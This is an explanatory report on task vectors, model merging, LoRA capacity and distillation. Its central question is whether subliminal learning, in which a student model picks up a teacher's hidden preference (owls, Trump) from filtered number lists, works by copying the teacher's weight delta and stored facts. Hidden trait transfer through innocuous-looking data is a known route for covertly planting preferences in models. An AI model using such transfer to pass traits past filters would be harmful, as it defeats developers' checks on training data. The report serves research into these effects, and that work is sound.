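# What weight changes between models with a shared base encode, and whether subliminal learning copies them

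## What are task vectors, model merging and subliminal learning?

A task vector is the change that further training makes to a language model's weights (its internal numbers). Model merging combines several of these changes, or several whole models, into one. Subliminal learning, first described in 2025, is an effect in which one model acquires a trait of another from text that has no visible connection with the trait. Merging is simplest, and subliminal learning is strongest, between models that started from the same weights. This suggests that the model that acquires the trait may end up with a rough copy of the other model's task vector. If so, it might acquire more than the trait, including facts that the other model had learned.

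### Weights, deltas and LoRA

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, mostly in large matrices. Developers first set the weights by training on a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on more specific examples. Here, "base model" means the model that fine-tuning starts from, which may be a finished chat model, though some authors use the term only for models without any chat training.

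Fine-tuning moves the weights a little, and the difference between end and start is the delta:

delta = fine-tuned weights − base weights

The delta has one entry for each weight in the model, equal to the fine-tuned value minus the base value. For example, a weight that moved from 0.31 to 0.29 has an entry of −0.02. Adding the whole delta to the base gives the fine-tuned model again.

Changing every weight is expensive in a large model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside each large one. The formula, as Nief, Fu and colleagues give it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), is

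W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where W₀ is the frozen matrix, α sets the size of the change, and r is the rank, which is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, the method can cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000. The delta for each matrix is then (α/r)BA. It is as large as the original matrix, but it can act along at most r independent directions.

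### Adding changes together

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the name "task vector" to the delta from fine-tuning on a single task, and proposed doing arithmetic with it. If θ stands for a model's weights and τ for a task vector, the edited model is

θ_new = θ + λτ

With λ = 1 and the base model as θ, the sum is the fine-tuned model. A λ between 0 and 1 applies part of the change, and a negative λ moves the model away from the task. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing different values on examples held back from training. The sum can be computed for any model with the same architecture, but the result isn't guaranteed to be useful.

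Model merging extends the idea to several fine-tuned models. *ResMerge* (2026) describes the standard merged model as the base plus a scaled sum of the deltas, W₀ + λ(Δ₁ + … + Δ_N). Plain averaging of the weights is the special case λ = 1/N, because each model equals the base plus its own delta, so their average equals the base plus the average delta.

This works well only because the models share a base. Two networks that started from different random weights can perform the same computation with their internal units in a different order, in which case entries at the same position in their weight matrices don't correspond. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that methods exist to align the units of such models before averaging. Models with a common base usually don't need that step.

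This report uses "task vector" for weights, as Ilharco and colleagues did when they coined the term, but it also has a second meaning. A model can pick up a rule from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it produces "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that one vector of activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it processes text, often summarises the rule. They knowingly reused the name "task vector" for it. Their vector is closer to a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour.

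### Distillation

Fine-tuning examples often come from another model. In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Distillation methods differ in how much of the teacher's output they give the student.

Sampled-token distillation uses only the text the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote a 7, training raises the student's probability of a 7, even if the teacher had given 8 almost the same probability. Logit distillation keeps that information because it trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which the teacher computes from raw scores called logits. Some versions match the whole vocabulary, while others save effort by matching only the most likely tokens. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) used the teacher's top 32. On average over many samples, the two methods change the student in the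 same direction, at least when the teacher samples from its full distribution, but a single example contains far more information in logit distillation.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. This trains the student to continue from its own mistakes, which training only on the teacher's text does not do. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a core technique for refining language models, used by the developers of Qwen3 and GLM-5, among others. At each position, the teacher may score the full vocabulary, a set of likely tokens, or only the token the student chose. The last version is also called "sampled-token", with the student doing the sampling.

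Matching probabilities requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a sum over all tokens v:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v)/Q(v)]

The order of P and Q matters. In rough terms, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that forward KL, with the teacher as P, penalises the student for giving a low probability to any token that is likely under the teacher, while reverse KL, with the student as P, penalises it for favouring tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues used forward KL in their logit distillation, while on-policy distillation commonly uses reverse KL.

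### The number-sequence experiment

Developers use distillation to teach a student model what a teacher model's examples demonstrate. In subliminal learning, the student acquires a trait that the examples do not demonstrate. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and introduced an experiment with number sequences that later work has mostly kept.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reuses the original code and starts from an openly available model such as Qwen2.5-7B. The teacher is this model with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. For owls, the prompt begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The researchers give the teacher short lists of numbers and ask it to add up to ten more, producing 30,000 continuations.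 A filter removes any that contain anything other than numbers in the requested format, and 10,000 continuations go on to the next step.

The student is a fresh copy of the same model without the owl prompt. It trains on the 10,000 number lists three times, using LoRA at rank 8. A control student trains the same way on number lists that the model generated without the owl prompt, because fine-tuning on thousands of number lists could by itself change a model's answers about animals. Both students then answer each of 50 neutral questions 100 times, such as "In one word, what is your favorite animal?", and the researchers count how often the teacher's animal comes up.

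Animal preferences passed to the Qwen student broadly as in the original work. In an extension to politicians, the control student mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher had the Trump prompt did so in about 78%. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a logistic regression classifier to tell a prompted teacher's numbers from control numbers. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is consistent with the data holding no obvious trace of the trait, although logistic regression is a fairly weak detector.

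However, the reproduction was uneven. After training on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students became less likely than the control to name the teacher's preferred animal. Another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect for any trait. In the animal experiments, training also reduced Qwen's share of valid answers from about 99% to about 50%, and most of the invalid answers did not cleanly name one animal.

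Training settings also matter a lot. Nief and colleagues found that the effect faded at very low and very high LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which is why their title calls it an artifact. But they used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned it separately for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the weakness at low ranks went away. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher prompted to love cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. "Artifact" therefore seems like the wrong word, since the effect can occur without LoRA, though it needs much more data.

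In subliminal learning, a shared base affects whether a trait passes from teacher to student. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found some transfer between different bases, though it was mostly much weaker.

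### The copy account

The importance of a shared base makes copying a natural guess. A delta shifts particular weights, so it has its usual effect only on a model in which those weights have the same function. If training on the teacher's numbers nudged the student's weights in the same directions as the teacher's had moved, the student could acquire the owl preference along with the rest of the teacher's delta. The copy account is the hypothesis that subliminal learning works this way, giving the student a partial, noisy copy of the teacher's delta. It contains two claims that need separate evidence.

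The first claim is about weights. It holds that the student's delta is a partial copy of the teacher's, or in symbols

δ_student = c·δ_teacher + remainder

with c clearly above zero and a remainder that comes from everything else the student learned. One test is the parameter cosine, the cosine of the angle between the two deltas when each is written out as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions among billions of weights have a cosine extremely close to 0, so even a small positive value can be informative, provided that a control student doesn't show it too. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student with the same starting weights moves in a direction aligned with its teacher. How large that alignment is in a real language model is a matter for measurement.

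A second measure, the functional cosine, compares behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the log-probabilities that the teacher and the student each assign to the tokens of some fixed text, and the functional cosine is the cosine between the teacher's changes and the student's. A high functional cosine with a parameter cosine near zero would count against copying, because it would mean that the student came to behave like the teacher through different changes to its weights.

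The standard experiment does not test the first claim directly, because its teacher has the same weights as the base model and therefore no delta. The teacher's love of owls comes entirely from the prompt. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a prompt's effect on a block of the network is mathematically the same as that of a rank-1 change to a weight matrix. But the change differs from token to token, so it is not one fixed delta that a student could copy. A direct test needs a teacher that acquired its trait through fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues both trained such teachers.

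The second claim is that the student acquires facts stored in the teacher's delta along with the trait. This does not follow from the first claim. If the student recovers a tenth of the teacher's delta, that tenth might consist mostly of changes that affect which numbers the teacher writes, and the weights that store an obscure fact may have almost no influence on those numbers. Nor does a student learning a fact show that it copied the teacher's weights, since it could have picked up the fact from hints that the filter missed.

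An owl preference is a disposition, meaning a tendency to choose one thing the model can already do over another. Qwen can name an owl before any fine-tuning, and a few sentences in a system prompt are enough to make it favour owls. A skill is an ability to get new cases right, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a phrase. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 39,600 counting examples and raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%.

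A fact is a specific piece of information that a model could not work out from general ability. Suppose fine-tuning taught a teacher that Ilse Tarnow, an invented person, was born in Riga. The base model has no link between that name and that city for later training to strengthen, so the student would have to get the link from the teacher. If the student answered "Riga" when asked where Tarnow was born, it might have acquired only a general leaning towards that answer. To rule this out, the researcher would also have to ask about other invented people and get different cities.

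## What does adding and subtracting weight changes show about what they hold?

If a student acquires a rough copy of its teacher's delta, what it picks up along with the trait depends on what the delta contains. The oldest evidence about the contents of deltas comes from task arithmetic, in which researchers add a delta, called a task vector, to a model or subtract it, then test which abilities have changed. For skills, it is roughly right to say that a delta holds an ability if adding the delta produces the ability and subtracting it weakens the ability, though strictly the experiments support a weaker claim.

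### Negation, addition and analogy

Ilharco and colleagues ran most of their 2022 experiments on CLIP, a family of models that match images with written descriptions. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image classification tasks, including ones on cars, handwritten digits, traffic signs and satellite photographs, and computed a task vector for each task.

Negation subtracts a scaled task vector from the model's weights, giving θ − λτ. For the largest CLIP model, this lowered average accuracy on the targeted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark used as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector that reduced ImageNet accuracy by the same amount lowered target-task accuracy only to 60.9%, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

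The method also worked on a language model. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. This lowered the original's rate of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and barely reduced how well it predicted Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning the original on non-toxic comments lowered the rate only to 1.8%.

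Addition uses the standard merging sum, θ + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_n). Models merged from two of the image tasks kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and the best model merged from all eight kept 91.2%.

Analogy uses three task vectors to stand in for a fourth. If A is to B as C is to D, then

τ_D = τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

Suppose a developer wants to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative but has labels only for Amazon reviews. The developer can take the vector for Amazon sentiment, add the vector from training on plain Yelp text, and subtract the one from training on plain Amazon text. With a small version of the text model T5, training on Amazon labels alone gave 88.6% accuracy on Yelp, and adding and subtracting the vectors raised it to 89.9%. Training on Yelp labels gave 91.1%, so the method closed about half the gap. With the large version, accuracy rose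 only from 95.0% to 95.1%, compared with 95.5% from training on Yelp labels.

### Merging in 2025 and 2026

Those image experiments had favourable conditions because the researchers fine-tuned every model themselves from one checkpoint and most of the tasks had little in common. Later results on language models are weaker.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged fine-tuned versions of four Llama and Qwen models, using 12 versions of each that other people had published. The versions had overlapping and sometimes conflicting purposes. Of six merging methods, only plain task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model across 16 benchmarks, and the gain was about 1% with all 12 versions. This is slightly surprising, because only a quarter of the versions beat their base individually and the average one was about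 1% worse. Hitit and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the versions hold complementary knowledge. It could also come from errors cancelling out, since they describe task arithmetic in this setting as in effect an average of the task vectors.

Merging models can greatly reduce their performance on the tasks each was trained for. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests, and merged the eight versions of each model. Task arithmetic lost between 14% and 22% of the separate models' accuracy on average. They also merged 25 random groups of eight published LoRA models based on Mistral-7B, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original performance.

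Merging has improved a good deal on the image benchmark. In *Escaping Optimization Stagnation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) scaled each block of the merged delta separately and repeated the process several times. Their merged model performed slightly better on average than the eight separately fine-tuned models. However, they set the scales using labelled examples from the tasks, so part of the result comes from further training.

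### Why sums can work

It isn't obvious why adding two lists of weight changes should give a model both skills. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, from May 2026, still describes why merging works as poorly understood, but parts of an explanation exist.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, began by stating what has to be true for task arithmetic to work. Each task vector must change the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. They call this property weight disentanglement. If f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ on input x, θ₀ is the base, and α_t is the scale of task vector τ_t, then

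f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_nτ_n) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t) when x belongs to task t

and the output is simply f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks. A model with this property would read a traffic sign in the same way whether or not someone had also added the vector for handwritten digits.

Real models have the property only approximately. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far they fall short by counting how often a second task vector changed the model's prediction on the first task's inputs. In CLIP, this was rare close to the base and became common when they scaled the vectors above their original size. That fits the usual finding that the best λ is below 1.

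Weight disentanglement is a stronger condition than having deltas at right angles. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks had cosines close to 0, and they speculated that this limits interference. But in a network that computes (w₁ + w₂)x, a change to w₁ is at right angles to a change to w₂, and each still alters the output for every nonzero x.

One simple explanation for task arithmetic would be that fine-tuning makes only small changes. For a small enough change, any smooth network is approximately linear in its weights:

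f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

Here ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. The right-hand side defines a simplified version of the network, called the linearised or "tangent-space" model, in which the effects of two deltas add exactly. If fine-tuning stayed within the range where the approximation is good, we would expect adding deltas to combine their effects.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by putting ordinary task vectors into the linearised model. On the smallest CLIP model, the sum of all eight vectors gave an average accuracy of 71.4% in the ordinary network but only 57.1% in the linearised one, compared with 48.4% for the base model. The sum's accuracy in the ordinary network therefore depended on effects that the linear approximation leaves out. When the researchers fine-tuned the linearised model itself, the resulting task vectors added better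 than ordinary ones, and their sum reached 76.5%. Linearity seems to help task arithmetic, but it doesn't seem to be the reason it works in ordinary models.

Even if the effects of weight changes added up exactly linearly, changes for different tasks could still interfere. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) point out in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* that the term τ·∇f(x; θ₀), the linear effect of one task's weight change τ on the output, can be far from zero on another task's inputs. They reduced this interference by updating only the weights to which the model's outputs are least sensitive. These were largely the same weights for every task, and deleting the least sensitive 10% as measured on one task barely changed accuracy on the others.

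A related regularity concerns the activations inside the network. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, compared pairs of models that shared a base but had different fine-tuning tasks. They found that averaging the weights roughly averages the activations at each layer. Writing f⁽ˡ⁾ for the activations at layer l, and θ_i and θ_j for the two models,

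f⁽ˡ⁾(αθ_i + (1−α)θ_j) ≈ αf⁽ˡ⁾(θ_i) + (1−α)f⁽ˡ⁾(θ_j)

for any α between 0 and 1. They call this cross-task linearity. In image networks, the two sides pointed in nearly the same direction and had nearly the same length. It would explain why a merged model can keep something of both parents, since each layer carries a blend of what the parents compute.

This is slightly at odds with the tangent-space test, in which a linear approximation lost a lot of accuracy. The two results are probably compatible, because both sides of the formula use activations from the full, non-linear networks, and "approximately equal" allows errors large enough to change some answers. Zhou and colleagues only conjecture the broader idea that fine-tuned networks behave roughly as linear maps from weights to activations.

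Whether adding or subtracting weight changes works also depends on how the tasks relate. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved when each works for a transformer with one layer and one attention head that learns yes-or-no tasks. In that setting, adding the weight changes for two tasks works when the tasks are unrelated or when learning one helps with the other. Subtracting a task's weight change removes that task when the two are unrelated or when learning one harms the other.

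They illustrated this with coloured digits that a network had to sort into odd and even. In the aligned pair of datasets, colour predicted the answer the same way in both. In the contradictory pair it predicted opposite answers, and in the irrelevant pair it predicted the answer in only one dataset. The table gives accuracy on the first and second datasets at the best scale for the second task vector.

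| Relation between tasks | After adding the second vector | After trying to remove the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8% / 88.4% | 95.0% / 50.3% |
| Aligned | 95.6% / 92.5% | 95.2% / 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 79.5% / 62.5% | 94.2% / 5.0% |

For aligned tasks, the best scale for removal was zero, because subtracting the second vector would also have damaged performance on the first task. The 5.0% in the last row is far below the roughly 50% that guessing would score, so forgetting alone would not explain it. A model that followed the first dataset's colour rule would score close to 5% on the second, where the rule is reversed. A low score after subtraction therefore shows that the model's answers have changed, but the underlying ability may still be there.

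### Why the starting weights have to match

So far every sum has used models with a common base. A very small network shows what goes wrong otherwise. The function relu(z) returns z when z is positive and 0 when it isn't, so

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

for every x. A network can compute this with two hidden units, one for relu(x) and the other for relu(−x). Swapping the two units, along with the weights going in and out of them, changes nothing about the output, because the order in which a network adds up its units is irrelevant. Averaging the original and the swapped weights gives a very different result:

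| Network | Into unit 1 | Into unit 2 | Out of unit 1 | Out of unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | x |
| Swapped | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | x |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both parents compute x perfectly, and their average outputs 0 whatever the input.

Moving a delta between the two networks fails in the same way. Suppose fine-tuning raises unit 1's outgoing weight from 1 to 2 in the original network, so that the network doubles positive inputs and leaves negative ones unchanged. The delta is +1 for that weight and 0 elsewhere. In the swapped network, unit 1 handles negative inputs and has an outgoing weight of −1. Adding the same delta changes that weight to 0, so the swapped network still returns positive inputs unchanged but now returns 0 for every negative input.

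In this example, swapping the units back makes the two networks identical. Large networks that were trained separately are harder to align, because they may not contain the same units even in a different order, and then alignment can only be approximate.

A shared starting point isn't enough either. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with models that all started from the same random weights instead of a pre-trained base. The separately trained models averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the model with all eight weight changes added scored 5.5%, against 5.3% for the untrained network. The researchers conclude that weight disentanglement arises during pre-training. So weight changes combine well when models share a pre-trained base, which is the usual situation in subliminal learning.

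### Interference, TIES and DARE

Interference occurs when two deltas are in the same model and one worsens the model's performance on the other's task. Its most visible form is when one delta raises a weight that the other lowers. Several methods try to reduce interference by modifying the deltas before adding them.

Hitit and colleagues describe TIES in three steps. It first trims each delta by setting all but the largest changes in each layer to zero. It then chooses a sign for each weight by consensus among the deltas, and finally combines only the entries with that sign. If three deltas change a weight by +0.03, +0.02 and −0.01, and all three changes survive the trimming, the chosen sign is positive and TIES leaves out the −0.01.

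DARE is a cruder method that drops entries of each delta at random and scales up the rest. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the remaining entries by 10, which keeps the expected value of each entry the same. Dropping entries makes it less likely that two deltas change the same weight. The method relies on each delta being redundant enough to keep its effect without the dropped entries.

Results for both methods vary a lot. Cao and colleagues compare them, and so do two other papers. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) compares them on several small language models across skills such as mathematics, instruction following and safety, and *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) compares them on five GLUE tasks.

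| Test | Plain sum | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B, average loss (lower is better) | 22.0% | 31.7% | 66.1% |
| Cao and colleagues: Qwen2.5-3B, average loss (lower is better) | 13.6% | 13.3% | 27.1% |
| *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough*: Llama 3.1 8B, average score | 0.435 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough*: Qwen3-4B, average score | 0.559 | 0.586 | 0.524 |
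| *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*: GLUE average | 79.5 | 78.9 | 77.9 (with TIES) |

TIES beat the plain sum on all four models in *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough*. But *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) reports that TIES on its own failed to produce usable output in preliminary tests.

When Hitit and colleagues merged all 12 versions, TIES stayed very close to the base, with an average gain of 0.13%. This is partly because, after tuning, they applied the TIES delta at a scale of 0.1 and the plain sum at a scale of 1. Two methods that work on the main directions of the deltas, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, did worse than the unchanged base, losing 2.4% and 5.4%. Both had moved the weights much further from the base than the other methods did.

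There is also some evidence that clashing entries are a poor predictor of whether merging fails. In the GLUE experiments by Cao and colleagues, the results depended much more on which tasks were merged than on the merging method. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on WNLI fell from 78.9% to between 17% and 44% under all five methods, while accuracy on SST-2 stayed above 94% under four of them and fell to 0 under the fifth, DARE. These failures were nearly unrelated to how often two deltas disagreed in sign, how much they differed in size, or the cosine between them, but were strongly related to differences between the models' internal activations.

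This matters for the copy account because the parameter cosine is the same kind of measurement, and it may be a poor indicator of how similarly two models behave.

### What a successful sum leaves open

Adding a single task vector to its own base at full scale restores the fine-tuned model by definition, so recovering the skill this way is expected. It is more informative that the skill often survives when the delta is scaled differently or combined with other deltas. Even then, the delta is sufficient only when added to a model near its original base, and that base may already have had much of the skill. The largest CLIP model scored 64.8% on the eight tasks before any fine-tuning. It would therefore be more accurate to attribute the skill to both the base and the delta.

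Successfully adding or subtracting a weight change also doesn't show where in it the skill lies. Iurada and colleagues fine-tuned only the least sensitive weights and got task vectors that added better than ordinary ones. So where a skill lies depends partly on the training method.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, give a more direct example of different weight changes leading to the same skills. They merged nine image models, then trained the merged model on a small amount of data from all nine tasks. When the models had been merged by a plain sum, this training raised average accuracy by 17.7 percentage points. They split the weight change from this training into a part that some combination of the nine task vectors could produce and a part that none could. Applying only the first part lowered accuracy by 0.04 points, so the gain required the second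 part.

That comparison makes the task vectors look a little worse than they are. Almost any direction among millions of weights lies mostly outside the span of nine given ones, and the part inside the span was only about an eleventh as long as the part outside. Tuning the scales of the task vectors also improved every merging method that Yang and colleagues tried. But the main result still holds, so a student could acquire its teacher's skill without much of its teacher's delta.

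The copy account also works only if part of a delta is useful. "Part" can mean two things, and one is the whole delta at a reduced scale. Ilharco and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy rose steadily as a model's weights moved from the base towards the fine-tuned version. They also found that a task vector settles into its final direction early in training, and that on two image tasks, adding a vector from a few hundred training steps gave nearly the full benefit. A scaled-down copy of the whole delta could therefore give a model some of the skill.

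The other sense is a selection of the delta's entries or directions. Wang and colleagues report results for TIES under negation, which involves only one task vector, so TIES presumably only trims it. Subtracting the trimmed vector from the largest CLIP model still cut accuracy on the target tasks from 64.9% to 26.6%, while subtracting the full vector cut it to 19.0%. Li and colleagues also prove that, for their one-layer transformer, low-rank versions of a delta and versions without its smallest rows keep nearly the same guarantees.

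These methods, however, start from the whole delta and select which parts to keep, usually the largest. DARE instead keeps a random subset and scales it up. A student trained on number lists would have neither the selection nor the rescaling, because what it receives would depend on which parts of the delta influence the numbers. These experiments also show little about particular facts, which most merging benchmarks do not test separately.

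## Do weight changes hold facts as well as skills?

Adding a full delta to its base gives back the fine-tuned model, so by definition the two together hold every fact that fine-tuning taught. That does little to settle the copy account, which depends on the facts that survive scaling a delta down, mixing it with others or removing part of it. LoRA deltas have plenty of room for facts, but recall seems to drop quickly when merging dilutes the deltas, especially for facts that the base was far from knowing.

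### How much can a LoRA delta store?

Counting facts is an awkward way to measure storage, because some facts are much easier to learn than others. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured bits instead. They trained LoRA adapters (the thin matrices B and A, saved apart from the base) on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token had 2,048 equally likely values, so a sequence carried 64 × log₂ 2048 = 704 bits. If the trained model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), the number of bits it has stored about x is

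m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

A model that gives the tokens equal probability has log₂ p(x) = −704 and so scores 0. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can only score higher by memorising them. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored sequences that the adapters had not been trained on, and these stayed below 0.25 bits each.

On a model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, while full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits and were still improving when training ended. At 2 bits per trained weight, a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 80 million bits. The students in the number-sequence experiment use rank 8, which would hold about 40 million bits on the same layers. An eight-digit identifier takes only 26.4 bits, so lack of space is very unlikely to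 explain why such a student fails to acquire a few of its teacher's facts.

Adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token position separately, stored about 1.5 times as much as equally large adapters on the attention layers, which move information between positions. Capacity depended surprisingly little on what the base had learned. Once the researchers added a single trainable number to scale the outputs, adapters stored 3.23 bits per weight on a base with random weights and 2.96 on a pre-trained one. So the delta can store arbitrary information without relying on the base's earlier training, although the delta is only usable with the base it was trained on.

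In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) used material closer to ordinary facts. The PhoneBook dataset pairs fictional names with phone numbers, and CounterFact contains deliberately false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on up to 20,000 tokens of these facts. Higher ranks stored more, but each rank had a limit beyond which recall fell sharply.

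The two studies seem to disagree about which ranks store information most efficiently. Tan and colleagues found that storage per trained weight rose from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16, whereas Back and colleagues found the most facts per weight at low ranks such as 4. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different amounts of data and training. Tan and colleagues trained their adapters on more information than the adapters could store, for up to 256,000 steps. Back and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps, and their 20,000 tokens may be too few to fill a large adapter.

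### Better scores without more facts

A weight change can greatly improve a model's performance in some area while holding few of that area's facts. Tan and colleagues showed this by training the same kind of adapter in two ways. The task was to read a field, such as an ID number, from a made-up personnel record in the prompt. They also planted secret codes in some of the training answers and nowhere else, so a model could later give a code only if it had memorised it.

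One set of adapters learned by ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, and the other by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model for producing correct answers. Both reached 100% accuracy on new records. But the fine-tuned adapters stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% of those in eight-digit codes, while the GRPO adapters stored none, because GRPO only rewards answers the model produces and the model hardly ever produced the codes. Two deltas can therefore give a model the same skill but differ completely in the facts they hold.

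Even with ordinary fine-tuning, how much of an eight-digit code the adapter stored depended heavily on how often the code appeared in the training set. The model went through the set three times. The adapter stored 4.5 of a code's 26.4 bits if the code appeared once in the set, and 23.8 bits if it appeared 16 times.

The format of the training data can also raise scores. Back and colleagues tested adapters on PaperQA, a set of 450 questions about the introductions to 15 recent papers. GPT-4.1 marked each answer out of 10. Llama scored 3.2 after training on the original text and 5.9 after training on question-and-answer pairs made from it. Some of the gain probably reflects better memorisation, but the researchers acknowledge that some could come from practice at answering questions.

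The choice of metric can also hide a model's recall of facts. Asked for the name of a planner, one model correctly answered "Diffuser", and GPT-4.1 gave the answer full marks. The same answer scored only 0.20 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping wording and runs up to 1, because the reference answer was a full sentence.

These problems make it hard to learn much about facts from experiments on continual pre-training, in which developers train a finished model further on a large body of specialist text. *Thomson* (2026) describes merging such a model with the version from before the extra training. The simplest kind of merge scales down the delta from the specialist text, and a partial copy might resemble that reduced delta. After further fine-tuning, the merged model scored higher on both specialist and general tests than a model without the specialist training, as long as that training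 had been strong enough. So a reduced delta can keep something useful. But a model can do better on a specialist test because it knows the vocabulary or reasons better about the subject, without knowing more facts, and the later fine-tuning may have restored some of what the scaling removed.

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) uses a better design for separating factual knowledge from answer quality. It merges a model trained on clinical text back into its starting model, then tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions and scores the quality of longer answers with preference rankings. Multiple choice removes most differences in style, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model learned the fact from the clinical text. The starting model may already have known it or been able to eliminate the other options. Training and testing models on invented facts avoids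 this problem.

### What happens to facts in a merge?

Averaging models should favour what they have in common. Suppose each of N deltas consists of a shared part s and a part uᵢ that only one model has. The average of the models is then

θ₀ + s + (1/N)(u₁ + … + u_N)

The shared part keeps its full size, while each model's own part shrinks to 1/N and has the other models' parts added to it.

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, found this pattern in BERT, an older language model. They fine-tuned six copies to judge whether film reviews were positive, and taught each copy a different artificial rule, such as choosing the label according to which of two special tokens appeared in the text. Every copy followed its own rule with over 95% accuracy. When they averaged the weights of all six, accuracy on the rules fell to around chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews was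 slightly better than in the separate models. When two models shared a rule, their average lost only a little accuracy on it.

The rules are a bit like facts because they are arbitrary associations. But each rule applies to a whole class of inputs, so it is only a rough proxy for a fact such as a person's birthplace.

Back and colleagues tested this more directly by training one adapter on each PaperQA paper and merging up to five of them with TIES. Although the merge always included the adapters needed to answer the question, scores were highest with one adapter and fell with each one added. *MeMo (2026)*, which also merges models trained on separate texts, argues that merging avoids the forgetting caused by training on one text after another. That may be right, but merging evidently causes some loss too.

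The merging method also mattered. With three adapters, TIES worked best and averaging came close. DARE did worse than both, and Back and colleagues suggest that its random dropping removes details needed for exact recall. A plain sum of the three deltas failed badly because it moved the weights too far from the base, and dividing the sum by three fixed most of the problem.

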